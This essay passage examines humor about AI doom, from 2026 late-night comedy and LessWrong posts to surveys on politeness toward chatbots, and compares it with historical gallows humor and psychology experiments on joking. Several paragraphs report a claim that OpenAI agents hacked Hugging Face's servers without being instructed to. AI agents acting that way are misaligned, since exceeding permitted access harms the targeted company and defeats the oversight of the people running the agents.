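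Comedians took up the subject within about a week. After President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, Jimmy Fallon said, "Well, I feel better," and doubted that Trump could beat the word game Wordle, let alone AI (Ray, *Jimmy Fallon Mocks Trump for Suggesting He's the Solution to AI Concerns*, 2026). At the end of the month, Trump wanted to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and Jimmy Kimmel joked that OpenAI must be "very excited" (Ray, *Jimmy Kimmel Rips Trump’s Push to Rename AI ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

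On *The Daily Show* on October 5, Jon Stewart joked about an accord Trump had just announced, under which the AI industry would largely police itself. Boyle (2026), in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift*, describes Stewart asking whether the companies had given Trump millions of dollars, then reluctantly reporting that they had. Stewart also played a clip of Cruz saying he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. "May I offer a third option: No killer robots," Stewart replied, and apologized in case someone else had already suggested it.

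He then argued with a computer-animated version of Jolly, the cuddly mascot of an AI agent from Meta. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026) recounts how Jolly danced, squeaked and wanted Stewart's power of attorney. When charm failed, it dropped the baby voice and threatened to infiltrate water systems and launch missiles. Carroll's account of comic monsters fits the sketch well, because the writers turn an adorable creature dangerous, and it stays funny because it can't really carry out its threats.

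Coxon, a guest on the same episode, told Stewart about AI agents from OpenAI that had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had instructed them to. *‘More Sobering Than I Imagined’* (Austin, 2026) reports that by the end Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and wondered how many people in the industry had spoken up about the dangers. He guessed ten or fifteen, which was far too low if signing a letter counts. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed one asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

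None of the hosts' jokes quoted here depends on the warning being ridiculous. Fallon's would work whether or not AI is dangerous, and Stewart's third option is funny only because killer robots are a bad idea. In the 2023 briefing, people laughed at the warning itself. But this comparison can't show that Americans as a whole had started to take AI doom more seriously. The three hosts would probably have mocked Trump over whatever he did that month, and entertainment sites reported only some of their lines. Other people, including Hamiel, were making fun of Coxon at the time.

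Stewart's episode shows that a comedian can joke about politicians and mascots for half a program and then let a frightened man talk. The jokes may have drawn people who would have skipped an interview about extinction, but they may also have left some viewers unwilling to believe it.

### Death with dignity

People who think doom is likely tend to make darker jokes. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on the forum LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity".

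The argument under this title was serious. A forum reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarizes it as the claim that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The argument is that people should still maximize the log odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to think of the work as helping humanity die with dignity.

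If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Every doubling of the odds counts equally on this scale, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half. A pessimist who measures progress this way can do valuable work without expecting to win. Yudkowsky was offering practical advice on how to keep going, though his title used the language of end-of-life care.

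Many readers couldn't tell how much of Yudkowsky's post was serious. The post was written as questions and answers, and in the sixth answer he half pretended that it was all an April Fools' joke. Readers asked again in the comments whether he was joking. One wrote "completely seriously" to ask how to help with the new strategy. Another said the post had brought them to tears and that people needed guidance on how to live with the idea of doom. Some wondered whether MIRI had lost its way.

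A colleague at MIRI eventually answered, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that only the title and the sixth answer were jokes. The colleague explained that the title was a joke because dying with dignity isn't a strategy, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up or that everyone there was equally gloomy. In a survey the year before, the five MIRI researchers who replied had put the risk that AI turns out badly at between 66% and 98%. One reader was still unimpressed, and thought it hardly surprising that people were confused by a post that joked about which parts were jokes.

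MIRI's later work supports the colleague's account, since an organization that had accepted extinction would have little reason to lobby anyone. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, and that it considered candor a good default.

Yudkowsky's post is close to Freud's idea of humor, since its title sounds resigned but its argument isn't. Freud also noticed that not everyone can enjoy this kind of humor. *Don't die with dignity* called the framing "demotivating and depressing" and preferred the card-game term "outs", meaning the cards that could still win a player the game. Both writers wanted people to keep working on survival but disagreed about which image would help. Yudkowsky found his own joke motivating, while at least one of his readers cried. Claims that gallows humor helps people cope with AI doom should probably distinguish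 between the people who make the jokes and the people who hear them.

Other jokes come from people who take the risk seriously and are laughing at their own side. On April Fools' Day 2023, three days after Yudkowsky's Time essay, a LessWrong user proposed that shutting down AI wouldn't be enough and that humanity should destroy all technology. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often worry about AI, *Introducing Deepgeek* presents an imaginary language model that constantly warns its users of impending doom. Its makers supposedly trained it on interviews with Yudkowsky and 42 exabytes of LessWrong comments, so that users never feel "even briefly optimistic about technology". The post's opening line, where writers on such forums normally state how confident they are, reads "Freaked out".

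The jokes in the Deepgeek post are about the habits of people who worry about AI doom, and people who are just as worried can find those habits funny. A reader who didn't know these forums could easily take the post for an attack by someone who thinks AI doom is nonsense.

### Manners for the uprising

In a milder joke that has spread well beyond these forums, people say they thank chatbots so that the machines will spare them later. Apolitical's *When the AI uprising comes* describes a meme in which a cheerful robot frees someone during the uprising as a reward for thanking ChatGPT. The person who posted it found it reassuring and credited her manners to being Canadian, but admitted that an AI that had taken over the world wouldn't care about politeness.

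In December 2024, the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, published on Future's website TechRadar, reports that 12% of respondents are polite to AI because they fear the consequences after a robot uprising.

The 12% is a share of AI users, not of everyone surveyed. Among the Americans, 51% used AI, 67% of those users were polite to it, and 18% of the polite ones gave an uprising as their reason. The British figures were 45%, 71% and 17%. In each country this works out to about 12% of AI users, or about 6% of the whole sample, which is roughly 60 people.

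TechRadar doesn't give the wording of the question, which matters a great deal here. All the other polite users, 82% in the United States and 83% in the United Kingdom, said they were polite because it was the nice or right thing to do. Since the two reasons add up to 100%, respondents probably had to choose between them. A person offered "it's nice" and "in case there's an uprising" may choose the uprising because it's the funnier answer. TechRadar says that some people are polite "only out of fear", but the survey results don't distinguish people who were afraid from people who answered for fun.

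Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports a much higher figure from a survey of 2,000 people, 39% of whom think our past behavior toward AI, Alexa, Siri and "all things robot" will one day be taken into account "somehow". "Somehow" could mean by a vengeful machine or by a company that keeps a record of every conversation. Most people who say please to a chatbot probably need no special reason. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* cites an informal online poll by Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, in which nearly half said they were often polite to ChatGPT and only about 16% said they "just give orders".

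These surveys show that the idea of a machine uprising is familiar enough for a pollster to offer it as an answer. To find out whether anyone believes in it, a pollster would have to ask respondents how likely they think an uprising is, preferably before any question about manners.

### The case for ridicule

Some people think laughing at AI is the best response to warnings that it will kill everyone. Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026), of the Ethnographic Institute of the Serbian Academy of Sciences and Arts, make the fullest argument for this view in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*. They argue that ridicule conveys more realistic risks than apocalyptic warnings do.

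During 2024 and 2025 the researchers collected articles about AI as an apocalyptic threat and, separately, humorous material about AI's mistakes. They found the humor on Facebook and Instagram and through Google searches for phrases such as "AI fails". Popular lists of the funniest failures contained more than a hundred examples, of which about fifty remained after the researchers removed repeats.

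Many of the jokes are about simple blunders. ChatGPT identified a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek as the Mona Lisa, and Google's chatbot recommended gasoline as a spicy addition to spaghetti sauce. Other jokes come from trick questions. A Serbian folk song includes the words *pa se napio*, "and then he got drunk", which become *pas Enapio*, "the dog Enapio", if the spaces are misplaced. When someone asked ChatGPT what breed Enapio was, it replied that he was a mixed breed and that the singer had chosen the name for her own dog.

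People also laugh at those who trusted AI. A lawyer cited precedents in court that ChatGPT had invented, and two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A chatbot meant to help New Yorkers run their businesses told them they could serve food that rodents had nibbled.

The researchers explain the laughter partly by the gap between what companies promise and what their products do. They also think it has practical value. People who have laughed at the invented precedents know that a chatbot can make things up, and they may check its work before they go to court themselves. They learn this from other users rather than from the companies that sell the tools. A warning of extinction gives an ordinary person nothing to check and very little to do, and Seymour and Serazio have argued that it also flatters the industry. A joke about Shrek doesn't flatter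 anyone, and it is easy to remember and pass on.

Trifunović and her colleagues expect amusement to turn back into fear once people notice how much of society is starting to depend on unreliable AI systems. They think this fear is justified and hope it will lead the public to demand better regulation. They also object to reserving the term "existential risk" for the end of humanity, because a danger can be existential for one person or one town. Their examples include ChatGPT telling journalists how to cut their veins.

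This is a good case for laughing at chatbots. As an answer to warnings of AI doom, it has several weaknesses.

The researchers studied humor about errors rather than jokes about doom. None of the jokes they describe addresses the arguments that Yudkowsky or Coxon makes. But one of the lists they used is billed as 28 failures that "prove we're safe from robot overlords (for now)", and another as 35 that prove the robots aren't taking over anytime soon. The people who wrote these titles were offering the blunders as reassurance, which fits poorly with the researchers' claim that ridicule doesn't soften people's perception of risk.

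They couldn't test that claim, because they analyzed jokes and didn't measure how audiences responded. Nobody knows whether the people who laughed at the gasoline recipe became more careful, became more relaxed or just shared it. The researchers cite a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people worry much more about AI's immediate harms than about existential ones. But Hoes and Gilardi also found that stories about existential risk don't reduce concern about immediate harms. If that's right, warnings of doom don't distract the public in the way critics fear, and there is less reason to dismiss them with jokes.

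The researchers' main political example can also support the opposite conclusion. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, the official in charge dismissed apocalyptic risks as science fiction, and discussion of all AI safety shrank to a side event. The researchers blame the people who had aggressively promoted the apocalyptic risks. One could equally blame the dismissal, since an official who dismisses the largest danger may find it easier to ignore the smaller ones. The reaction to Coxon in 2026 is mixed evidence. His warning got politicians in both American parties talking about the risk within days, but before the month ended Trump announced that the companies would police themselves.

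The argument also depends on how capable AI is, which has changed since the researchers collected their jokes. They describe the AI in this humor as an odd but useless combination of a machine and a clownish mind, and find it funny that anything threatening could grow out of it. In October 2026, Coxon described to Stewart a group of AI agents that had worked together to hack another company without being told to, which doesn't fit the researchers' description. AI also still blunders, and a headline beside Boyle's article that month was about a teenage hiker whose AI-planned route had gone badly wrong.

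Blunders by AI systems are weak evidence about the risk of doom. A system can break into a company's servers and still send a hiker the wrong way, and Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous because it is brilliant at pursuing a stupid goal. A person who laughs at a chatbot's directions may be right not to trust them, but bad directions are no reason to think that a more capable system would be safe.

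## Jokes under the threat of nuclear war and after disasters

Jokes about nuclear weapons and disasters are the best record of how people joke when the danger isn't in dispute. People have joked for 80 years about nuclear weapons, which nobody doubts can destroy a city, and about disasters that had killed people only hours earlier. Most people who joke about AI doom can tell themselves that it may never happen, unlike the Czechs who joked about the German occupation in 1939 and could see the soldiers from their windows. Old jokes are much easier to collect than evidence of how they affected anyone.

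### Whispered jokes

The sociologist Antonin Obrdlik lived in Czechoslovakia for some months under German occupation and wrote down the jokes he heard, which he discussed in a 1942 article, "Gallows Humor". He thought the jokes kept up the tellers' spirits and unsettled the occupiers, who looked insecure whenever they punished someone for joking. He therefore treated joking as a gauge of morale, and would have worried if it had stopped, because he believed that people who still made fun of their rulers hadn't given up.

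Obrdlik also took the jokes as proof of a vigorous resistance movement, but he seems to have been wrong. *Humour and Protest*, by the sociologist Christie Davies (2007), cites later research by the historian Chad Bryant, who found that the Czech resistance was negligible in size and achieved nothing. People regularly sent the latest jokes to the Czech government in exile in London as a sign of resistance, and had little else to report. After the war, many people in occupied Europe remembered their jokes with pleasure and offered them as evidence that they had resisted, though most had collaborated to some extent.

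Historians of Nazi Germany have the same difficulty with "whisper jokes" about Hitler and Goering. German History in Documents and Images notes that telling one was risky but leaves open whether it was an act of resistance. Someone who puts a shoggoth sticker on a laptop today may also later remember doing so as taking a stand.

Bryant's finding doesn't refute Obrdlik's other claim, that the jokes made frightened people feel better. Jokes told in the Soviet Union during Stalin's mass arrests of 1937 and 1938 are more useful here. In *More than Resistance*, Waterlow studied the criminal records of several hundred people sentenced for telling jokes, most often to ten years in the labor camps. In one joke, a teacher asks a pupil who wrote *Eugene Onegin*, Pushkin's famous poem, and the boy answers, "Not me!" His parents also insist that he didn't write it. The teacher mentions this to an acquaintance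 in the secret police, who later reports proudly that the whole family has confessed to writing it.

Waterlow thinks such jokes helped because people could neither prevent the arrests nor understand them. Nobody expects a joke to make strict sense, so someone who turned an arrest into a joke no longer had to explain it. Joking also gave people a brief feeling of control. But Waterlow argues that by joking, people also unknowingly reconciled themselves to the conditions they were mocking. Making a scathing remark reassured them that they weren't fools, and then they went back to work.

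The files are better evidence of what people joked about than of how they felt. Many of the arrested jokers seemed shocked that anyone considered their jokes anti-Soviet, but prisoners under interrogation had good reason to appear shocked. The files also can't show that anyone would have acted more bravely without the jokes. Ordinary people could do very little in 1937. People who fear AI doom can vote, protest or leave their jobs, so they have more to lose if joking reconciles them to the danger.

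### From the atomic cocktail to Tom Lehrer

Americans began joking about the atomic bomb within days of the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The Washington Press Club served an "Atomic Cocktail" of gin and Pernod. A radio newscaster compared the ruined city to Ebbets Field, the Brooklyn baseball stadium, after a game between the Dodgers and the Giants. A Hollywood starlet launched her career as the "anatomic bomb". In *By the Bomb's Early Light*, the historian Paul Boyer (1985) traced the bomb through the cartoons, slang, song lyrics and radio programs of the period, and found that it had quickly become part of everyday American life.

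These early jokes weren't gallows humor, because only the United States had the bomb and the people it had killed were Japanese. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Americans who joked about nuclear war were joking about their own possible deaths.

The mathematician Tom Lehrer wrote comic songs about nuclear war. In "We Will All Go Together When We Go" (1959), he cheerfully points out that a nuclear war would end grief, because nobody would be left to mourn. He introduced "So Long, Mom" (1965) by saying that if any songs were going to come out of World War III, people had better start writing them now. The narrator is a bomber pilot who promises to look for his mother when the war is over, an hour and a half later.

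Both songs follow a familiar form, the revival hymn or the soldier's farewell, and change only the facts. Under benign violation theory, listeners would laugh because the comfortable tune contrasts with the content. But Lehrer's listeners also had to notice what was wrong with the comfort, since the pilot's promise is funny only to someone who understands that his mother will probably be dead.

### Why *Dr. Strangelove* is a comedy

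*Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the most famous comedy about nuclear war, started as a thriller. Stanley Kubrick wanted to film *Red Alert* (1958), a serious novel by Peter George in which an unbalanced American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. As Kubrick imagined the scenes in detail, he kept having to leave out absurd details because they would have made people laugh. He came to think that those details were close to the heart of the scenes, and he brought in the satirist Terry Southern and made the film a comedy.

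In one scene of *Dr. Strangelove*, an officer has worked out the code that will recall the bombers, but he doesn't have enough change for the pay phone. He orders a soldier to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine, and the soldier objects that it's private property. The need for coins is a realistic detail that a serious thriller would leave out.

The plot's main joke comes from the theory of deterrence, which holds that a country can prevent an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. The Soviets have built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks them. They haven't told anyone, because their premier loves surprises and planned to announce it on Monday. To get the joke, a viewer has to understand that a threat can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it.

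Bosley Crowther, the film critic of *The New York Times*, called *Dr. Strangelove* "the most shattering sick joke" he had ever come across. He admired parts of it but was troubled by its contempt for the whole defense establishment, up to the president. Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, defended the film in a letter to the paper. He called it "the first break in the catatonic cold war trance" and wrote that the sick thing was the country's nuclear policy, which had been adopted without any real public debate. Mumford had been calling the planners of nuclear war madmen since 1946, so he probably thought a film that portrayed them that way was overdue.

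Crowther and Mumford both saw contempt in Kubrick's film, but Crowther thought Kubrick was ridiculing the people who kept the country safe, while Mumford thought those people were putting it in danger. Both assumed the ridicule would affect how viewers thought, but their only evidence was their own reactions.

*Fail-Safe*, a solemn film with nearly the same plot as *Dr. Strangelove*, came out later in 1964 and sold far fewer tickets. This is only weak evidence that people will go to a comedy about a subject they would otherwise avoid, because *Dr. Strangelove* also came out first and had Peter Sellers in three roles.

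### Official advice

In 1980 the British government began selling *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told householders how to prepare for a nuclear attack. It recommended whitewashing the windows to reflect the heat, leaning doors against an inside wall to make a shelter, and storing enough food for two weeks. Comedians mocked this advice with little exaggeration. In a 1982 episode of the sitcom *The Young Ones*, an unexploded atom bomb lands in a student house, and Neil, the hippie, consults the booklet and paints himself white.

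Raymond Briggs used official British advice on surviving a nuclear attack in *When the Wind Blows* (1982), a comic book about a retired couple who trust the government completely. They build a shelter from doors and follow every instruction they can remember, then slowly die of radiation sickness while telling each other that help is coming. The book becomes less funny as they get sicker, though they remain just as trusting.

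Both parodies mock the advice and the officials who gave it. Like Jon Stewart's joke about having no killer robots, they depend on the audience thinking the danger is real. At the White House in 2023, by contrast, the reporters laughed at a prediction of danger. A joke about a company's plan for surviving its own AI would belong with the British parodies.

### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that they had soon stopped feeling anything about the dead and dying around them, although they could still see what was happening. Lifton called this psychic numbing. He thought it protected the survivors at first, because no one who felt all of it could have escaped the city.

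He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion, including those who designed the weapons and members of the public who knew about them and carried on as usual. In his account, people know that a war could kill everyone but cut that knowledge off from the emotion that should go with it. This defense had once helped people survive, but it could contribute to their deaths because people who don't feel a danger have little impulse to do anything about it.

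Mumford's word "trance" describes something very similar, and he believed that a comedy had broken it. Vosmer (2022) makes a broader version of this case in *The Matrices of Black Humor and Death*, arguing that people use black humor to communicate a repressed fear of death and that it breaks down society's prohibitions on the subject. Her evidence is her own reading of war literature, films, music and fiction. Such a reading can show that a work brings up death, but readers and viewers may still be numb when they finish it.

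Humor could equally be part of the numbing. Waterlow's account of jokes under Stalin suggests this, since the people who joked ended up better able to live with the arrests. An audience that enjoys singing along with Lehrer about the end of the world also seems to be thinking about extinction without the emotion that would normally accompany it. If a joke breaks the numbing, people should be more frightened afterward, or at least more inclined to act, whereas if it is part of the numbing, they should know as much as before but feel less.

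The same joke could do either, depending on who hears it. Lifton would probably have recognized the tone of the p(doom) talk at Levin's party in San Francisco. But when the product manager mentioned the researcher's new Tesla, she pointed out the gap between what he said he believed and how he was living, which is the gap Lifton wanted people to notice.

### Challenger and Chernobyl

People tell jokes about nuclear war before the event, as they do with AI doom, whereas disaster jokes are told afterward, usually by people who were never in danger. Folklorists have collected disaster jokes systematically since the 1980s, so there is far more research on them than on nuclear war jokes.

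The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on live television on January 28, 1986, killing seven people, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. Barre Toelken, a folklorist at Utah State University, recalled hearing jokes about it within 20 minutes (Deseret News' *Sick jokes help nation cope with horrific tragedy*). One joke was that NASA's favorite drink is Seven-Up with a splash.

Elliott Oring, another folklorist, noticed that many of the jokes used brand names from television commercials. Beer commercials of the time showed people asking for a light and getting something on fire, and in another joke someone on board the shuttle asks for a light and has to explain that he meant a Bud Light. Oring read the jokes as a comment on the news coverage. He pointed out that television news places a report of a disaster between commercials every evening, so a joke that puts the shuttle next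 to a soft drink is no more incongruous than the broadcast in which people learned about the deaths.

Three months later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The anthropologist László Kürti collected jokes about it that people told in Hungary and elsewhere, and Davies (2003) quotes several of them in *Jokes That Follow Mass-Mediated Disasters in a Global Electronic Age*. One describes the May Day parade in Kiev, which went ahead five days after the explosion. The party activists march in the first row, followed by the youth activists, the union activists and finally the radioactivists. In another, people save money by buying bread from Kiev instead of light bulbs.

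American television covered Challenger almost without pause, while Soviet officials told people very little about Chernobyl. Chernobyl jokes therefore had a use that Challenger jokes didn't. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1986) always asked for the latest joke when she arrived in Eastern Europe, because political questions made people nervous and there were no opinion surveys. Asking for a joke was a way to find out what people thought of Chernobyl.

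This is some of the best historical evidence that jokes can raise awareness of a danger. Someone who heard the joke about the bread learned, without any official statement, that other people thought the food was contaminated. Jokes about AI would be most useful in this way if companies or governments hid what they knew, but in 2026 anyone who wants a frank warning about AI can get one from the people who build it.

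### After September 11

Comedians and television networks largely stopped joking after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Later that month, Gilbert Gottfried told a New York audience that he couldn't get a direct flight to Los Angeles because the plane had to stop at the Empire State Building. Someone shouted "Too soon!"

In *A Model for Collecting and Interpreting World Trade Center Disaster Jokes*, Ellis (2001) used this silence to make predictions about jokes that, as far as he could tell, weren't yet in circulation, which was unusual in the study of humor. He was writing the essay on September 20, and it appeared in October. Jokes about Challenger had taken 17 days to attract public notice, so he expected the new ones to do so 17 to 22 days after the attacks, peak in the first half of October and nearly disappear by the end of the month. He also expected them to reuse old jokes, spread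 by e-mail and focus on the pictures of the towers that television kept repeating.

Ellis was right about e-mail, but joking resumed sooner than he expected. *Newslore*, a study of folklore on the internet, examines e-mails from the week after the September 11 attacks and describes only a brief silence. Most of the jokes mocked safe targets, Osama bin Laden and the Muslim world. Ellis's follow-up essay, which Narváez (2003) included in the collection *Of Corpse*, found that American jokes often called for revenge, while British ones combined the attacks with television, such as a cooking show on which bin Laden would make a big apple crumble.

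Giselinde Kuipers (2002), in *Media culture and internet disaster jokes*, studied a collection of picture jokes about the September 11 attacks. Many combined pieces of news photographs with images from films, advertisements and cartoons. In one, King Kong stands on the World Trade Center and swats the planes away, and the caption asks where he was when we needed him. Kuipers saw these pictures as playing with the media and with the solemn tone everyone was supposed to take about the attacks. The King Kong picture also fits a simpler explanation, that people badly wished someone had stopped the planes.

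Jokes about 9/11 have lasted much longer than folklorists expected. West Virginia University's *9/11 jokes* archive explains that people almost never tell jokes about a particular disaster again once the shock has passed. Twenty-five years after the attacks, The Nation (2026) found people still joking about them online, including many too young to remember them. Sarah Senk, who has taught a course on 9/11 in cultural memory, explained their detachment by saying "it's not just you weren't there; you weren't then."

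### Coping or talking back

Toelken called jokes a culturally developed way of dealing with "anxieties and shared concerns". Ellis agreed, and expected the jokes about September 11 to show that Americans were reaching the end of their grief. Csaszi (2003), who studied how Hungarians received the same jokes, summarizes Ellis's view that a joke expresses the most threatening part of an experience and takes away its power by making it funny.

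Davies thought this was mostly wrong. He blamed television broadcasters, who showed viewers horrifying pictures of strangers and then told them how to feel. He called this "emotional hegemony" and compared it with communist governments telling people what to think. In both cases, he argued, people joked because someone had a monopoly on the proper way to talk. They could be truly upset by a disaster and still enjoy breaking the rule. He gave the example of Israel, where sick jokes about the Holocaust appeared among students after schools had to teach it, and explained that "young people resist secular preaching."

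Neither side thinks the jokers mainly wanted to hurt the victims. Oring's *The Consolations of Humor* calls aggression a seriously misguided explanation for jokes, and Davies found no sign that the jokers relished real disasters.

Some evidence fits both readings. After President Kennedy's assassination, researchers at Yale identified students who got over their grief faster than most people and agreed that the president's death had received too much attention. Ellis noticed that people of the same age and sex as these students were the most likely to pass on Challenger jokes, and he took this as a sign that joking goes with healthy closure. But Davies would also expect people tired of solemn television to complain that a death had received too much attention.

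Other evidence helps separate coping from irritation with television as explanations. Rescue workers at the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire joked among themselves within days but often hid the joking from their families. They had seen the bodies, so coping explains their jokes much better than irritation with television does. When a bonfire collapsed at Texas A&M University in 1999 and killed students, no cycle of jokes followed, although the accident was national news. If grief alone produced these jokes, there should have been many. Ellis thought there were none because the people most affected belonged to the community where it happened. People close to a disaster probably joke privately to get through it, while the jokes that spread around the world probably come from people who only watched.

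In *Early Titanic Jokes*, Chovanec (2019) found several jokes about the sinking that Czech periodicals printed in 1912, the year it happened. Davies therefore went too far when he claimed that disaster jokes hardly existed before television. Chovanec suggests that any kind of media coverage, even without pictures, can give people enough shared knowledge to joke about. This doesn't undermine the rest of Davies's argument, since newspaper coverage can also be solemn, but it makes his account of how television forces incongruous images on its viewers less important.

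If Davies is right about why people joke, the number of jokes about AI doom should rise whenever the warnings become solemn and hard to avoid, as they did after Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026. An increase might only show that people were tired of hearing about the subject, and wouldn't show that they were more or less frightened. Technology also affects the count. Davies reported fewer than 50 recorded jokes about Challenger and more than 300 about the death of Princess Diana in 1997, when people could share them online. By the time Rintel (2013) wrote *Crisis memes*, people were adapting ready-made picture formats to disasters that journalists were still reporting.

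AI doom also differs from all these disasters because it has no victims or footage yet. People who joke about it don't have to worry about meeting a bereaved family, but they also can't feel that it's safely over.

### Cause, symptom or substitute

Obrdlik believed that jokes weakened an oppressor. Other scholars have called them a safety valve that helps an oppressor stay in power. Davies doubted both claims, and noted that nobody had demonstrated either effect across a whole society. He wrote that jokes are "a thermometer not a thermostat", meaning that they can indicate what is happening in a society but have little influence on it.

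It is hard to judge the state of a society from its jokes. Soviet citizens told far more jokes about Brezhnev than about Stalin, whose rule was much worse, mainly because joking had become safer. In the early 1980s, Davies's Bulgarian colleagues told him political jokes in a crowded restaurant, and their only precaution was to call Brezhnev "Mister B". Davies saw the jokes as a sign that communism could collapse quickly, and he gave a paper on the subject in 1985, before it did. But Spaniards also told many jokes about Franco in his last years, and he stayed in power until he died.

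Some scholars have argued that joking replaces action, because the jokes seem to stop when a revolt begins. Davies replied that circumstances decide whether joking or action is possible. When the Norwegian resistance grew stronger late in the Second World War, its members kept joking alongside more serious activity, as Czech protesters did in 1968. He compared the jokes to an attractive decoration on the scabbard rather than to the sword itself.

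It is also hard to tell whether jokes about nuclear war encouraged protest. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 in 1984. But the growth began after NATO decided in December 1979 to station new missiles in Europe, and tens of thousands of people had already marched in London by the end of 1980. The *Young Ones* episode in which Neil paints himself white and Briggs's *When the Wind Blows* both appeared in 1982, so they can't have started the revival, though they may have helped it along. The historian E. P. Thompson had already used a joke for a plainly political purpose in 1980, when he called his serious pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, a parody of the title of the government's booklet *Protect and Survive*.

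*Dr. Strangelove* opened five months after the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and American protest against the bomb then declined. The treaty and the Vietnam War are much more likely to explain the decline than nuclear humor, although a critic of such humor could say that people had laughed instead of protesting.

No well-known study has measured whether Lehrer's songs, Kubrick's film or the British parodies changed anyone's attitude to nuclear weapons or led anyone to join a protest. Lehrer thought he had little influence and said he wasn't even preaching to the converted, only "titillating the converted". He liked to repeat the comedian Peter Cook's sarcastic remark that the wonderful Berlin cabarets of the 1930s had done so much to stop Hitler.

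The historical record can't show whether jokes about a catastrophe caused political action, followed it or took its place. To find out, someone would have had to ask people about the bomb before and after they heard Tom Lehrer's songs, and compare them with people who heard the same warnings in a serious form.

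## Studies of whether joking helps people bear a threat

Psychologists have tested whether joking helps by upsetting people, having some of them hear or make a joke, and then asking everyone how they feel. The people who joked usually feel better, at least for a few minutes. But the experiments usually upset people with a photograph, which they can forget about when they go home, whereas people who expect AI doom can't leave the threat behind.

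### Looking away or looking again

Psychologists have proposed two main ways that a joke could reduce distress. It could distract people, by taking up attention that the distress would otherwise use, or it could help them reappraise the upsetting event, by giving it another meaning so that thinking about it hurts less. *Differential effects of stress-related and stress-unrelated humor in remitted depression* links these mechanisms to what the joke is about. People who joke about something unrelated to their troubles get relief mainly from distraction, while people who joke about the troubles themselves have to keep thinking about them, so their relief comes mainly from reappraisal.

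Someone who lies awake worrying about AI catastrophe may watch a funny cat video for distraction, but if they laugh at a drawing of a shoggoth, they are still thinking about AI.

Strick, Holland and colleagues (2009), in *Finding Comfort in a Joke*, tested whether humor relieves bad feelings by distracting people. Getting a joke takes mental effort, because the listener has to work out how its mismatched parts fit together. They expected this effort to leave less room for bad feelings. Their participants looked at unpleasant pictures, each followed by something funny or by something equally pleasant that wasn't funny. The funny material reduced bad feelings more, so its pleasantness alone didn't explain the effect. In-Mind's *Do the Math* describes a similar result from this research, in which pleasant pictures relieved a bad mood when shown with a short riddle but not on their own.

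If distraction explains the relief, it doesn't matter much what the joke is about, or even whether it's a joke. In-Mind also describes an experiment in which sorting countries from most to least industrialized helped people in a depressed mood more than walking back and forth did. For someone who fears AI, a crossword might be as comforting as a joke about paperclips, though the joke is easier to share.

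The body seems to respond to humor as well. In *A short humorous intervention protects against subsequent psychological stress* (2021), people briefly exposed to humor before a stressful experience felt less stress and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. They also tolerated more pain, but so did people in other experiments who watched sad films or listened to their favorite music. The researchers couldn't tell whether distraction was the reason.

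### Good-natured and mocking jokes

Samson and Gross (2012), in *Humour as emotion regulation*, asked people to make the jokes themselves. Forty people, nearly all of them students at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, looked at 30 photographs of things like corpses, car accidents and dental examinations. After each one, they rated their negative and positive emotions on scales from 0 to 6. They then viewed the photographs again. This time they simply looked at ten, tried to find something good-natured to laugh at in another ten, and tried to mock what they saw in the other ten from a position of superiority.

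Each photograph in the joking rounds came with a sample joke for anyone who was stuck. For a photo of a snake with its prey, the good-natured sample was that someone had "bitten off more than they can chew", and the mocking one was "Nourishing my future handbag."

When people first saw the photographs, their negative emotion averaged 3.42 on a seven-point scale. On the second viewing it fell by 0.26 points when they just looked, 0.58 when they mocked and 0.89 when they made good-natured jokes. Samson and Gross repeated the experiment with 37 Stanford students, whose negative emotion started at 3.92 and fell by 0.11, 0.54 and 0.78. People still felt bad about the corpses, but good-natured joking reduced negative emotion by about two-thirds of a point more than just looking again did, and mocking by between a third and a half of a point more. Both kinds of joking also increased positive emotion,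 good-natured joking more so.

The Stanford students found the two kinds of joke equally hard to produce, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. They may instead have said they were amused because a researcher had just told them to be. Only one student correctly guessed the experiment's purpose, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Samson and Gross suspect that good-natured joking works by reappraisal. They reason that a kind joke shouldn't be any more distracting than an unkind one, so distraction can't easily explain why the kind joke helps more. They admit that their experiments didn't test this. *Humour as emotion regulation and resource in autism* (2026) draws on the same experiments to suggest that encouraging good-natured humor may make people more resilient, but 77 people looking at photographs is weak evidence for that.

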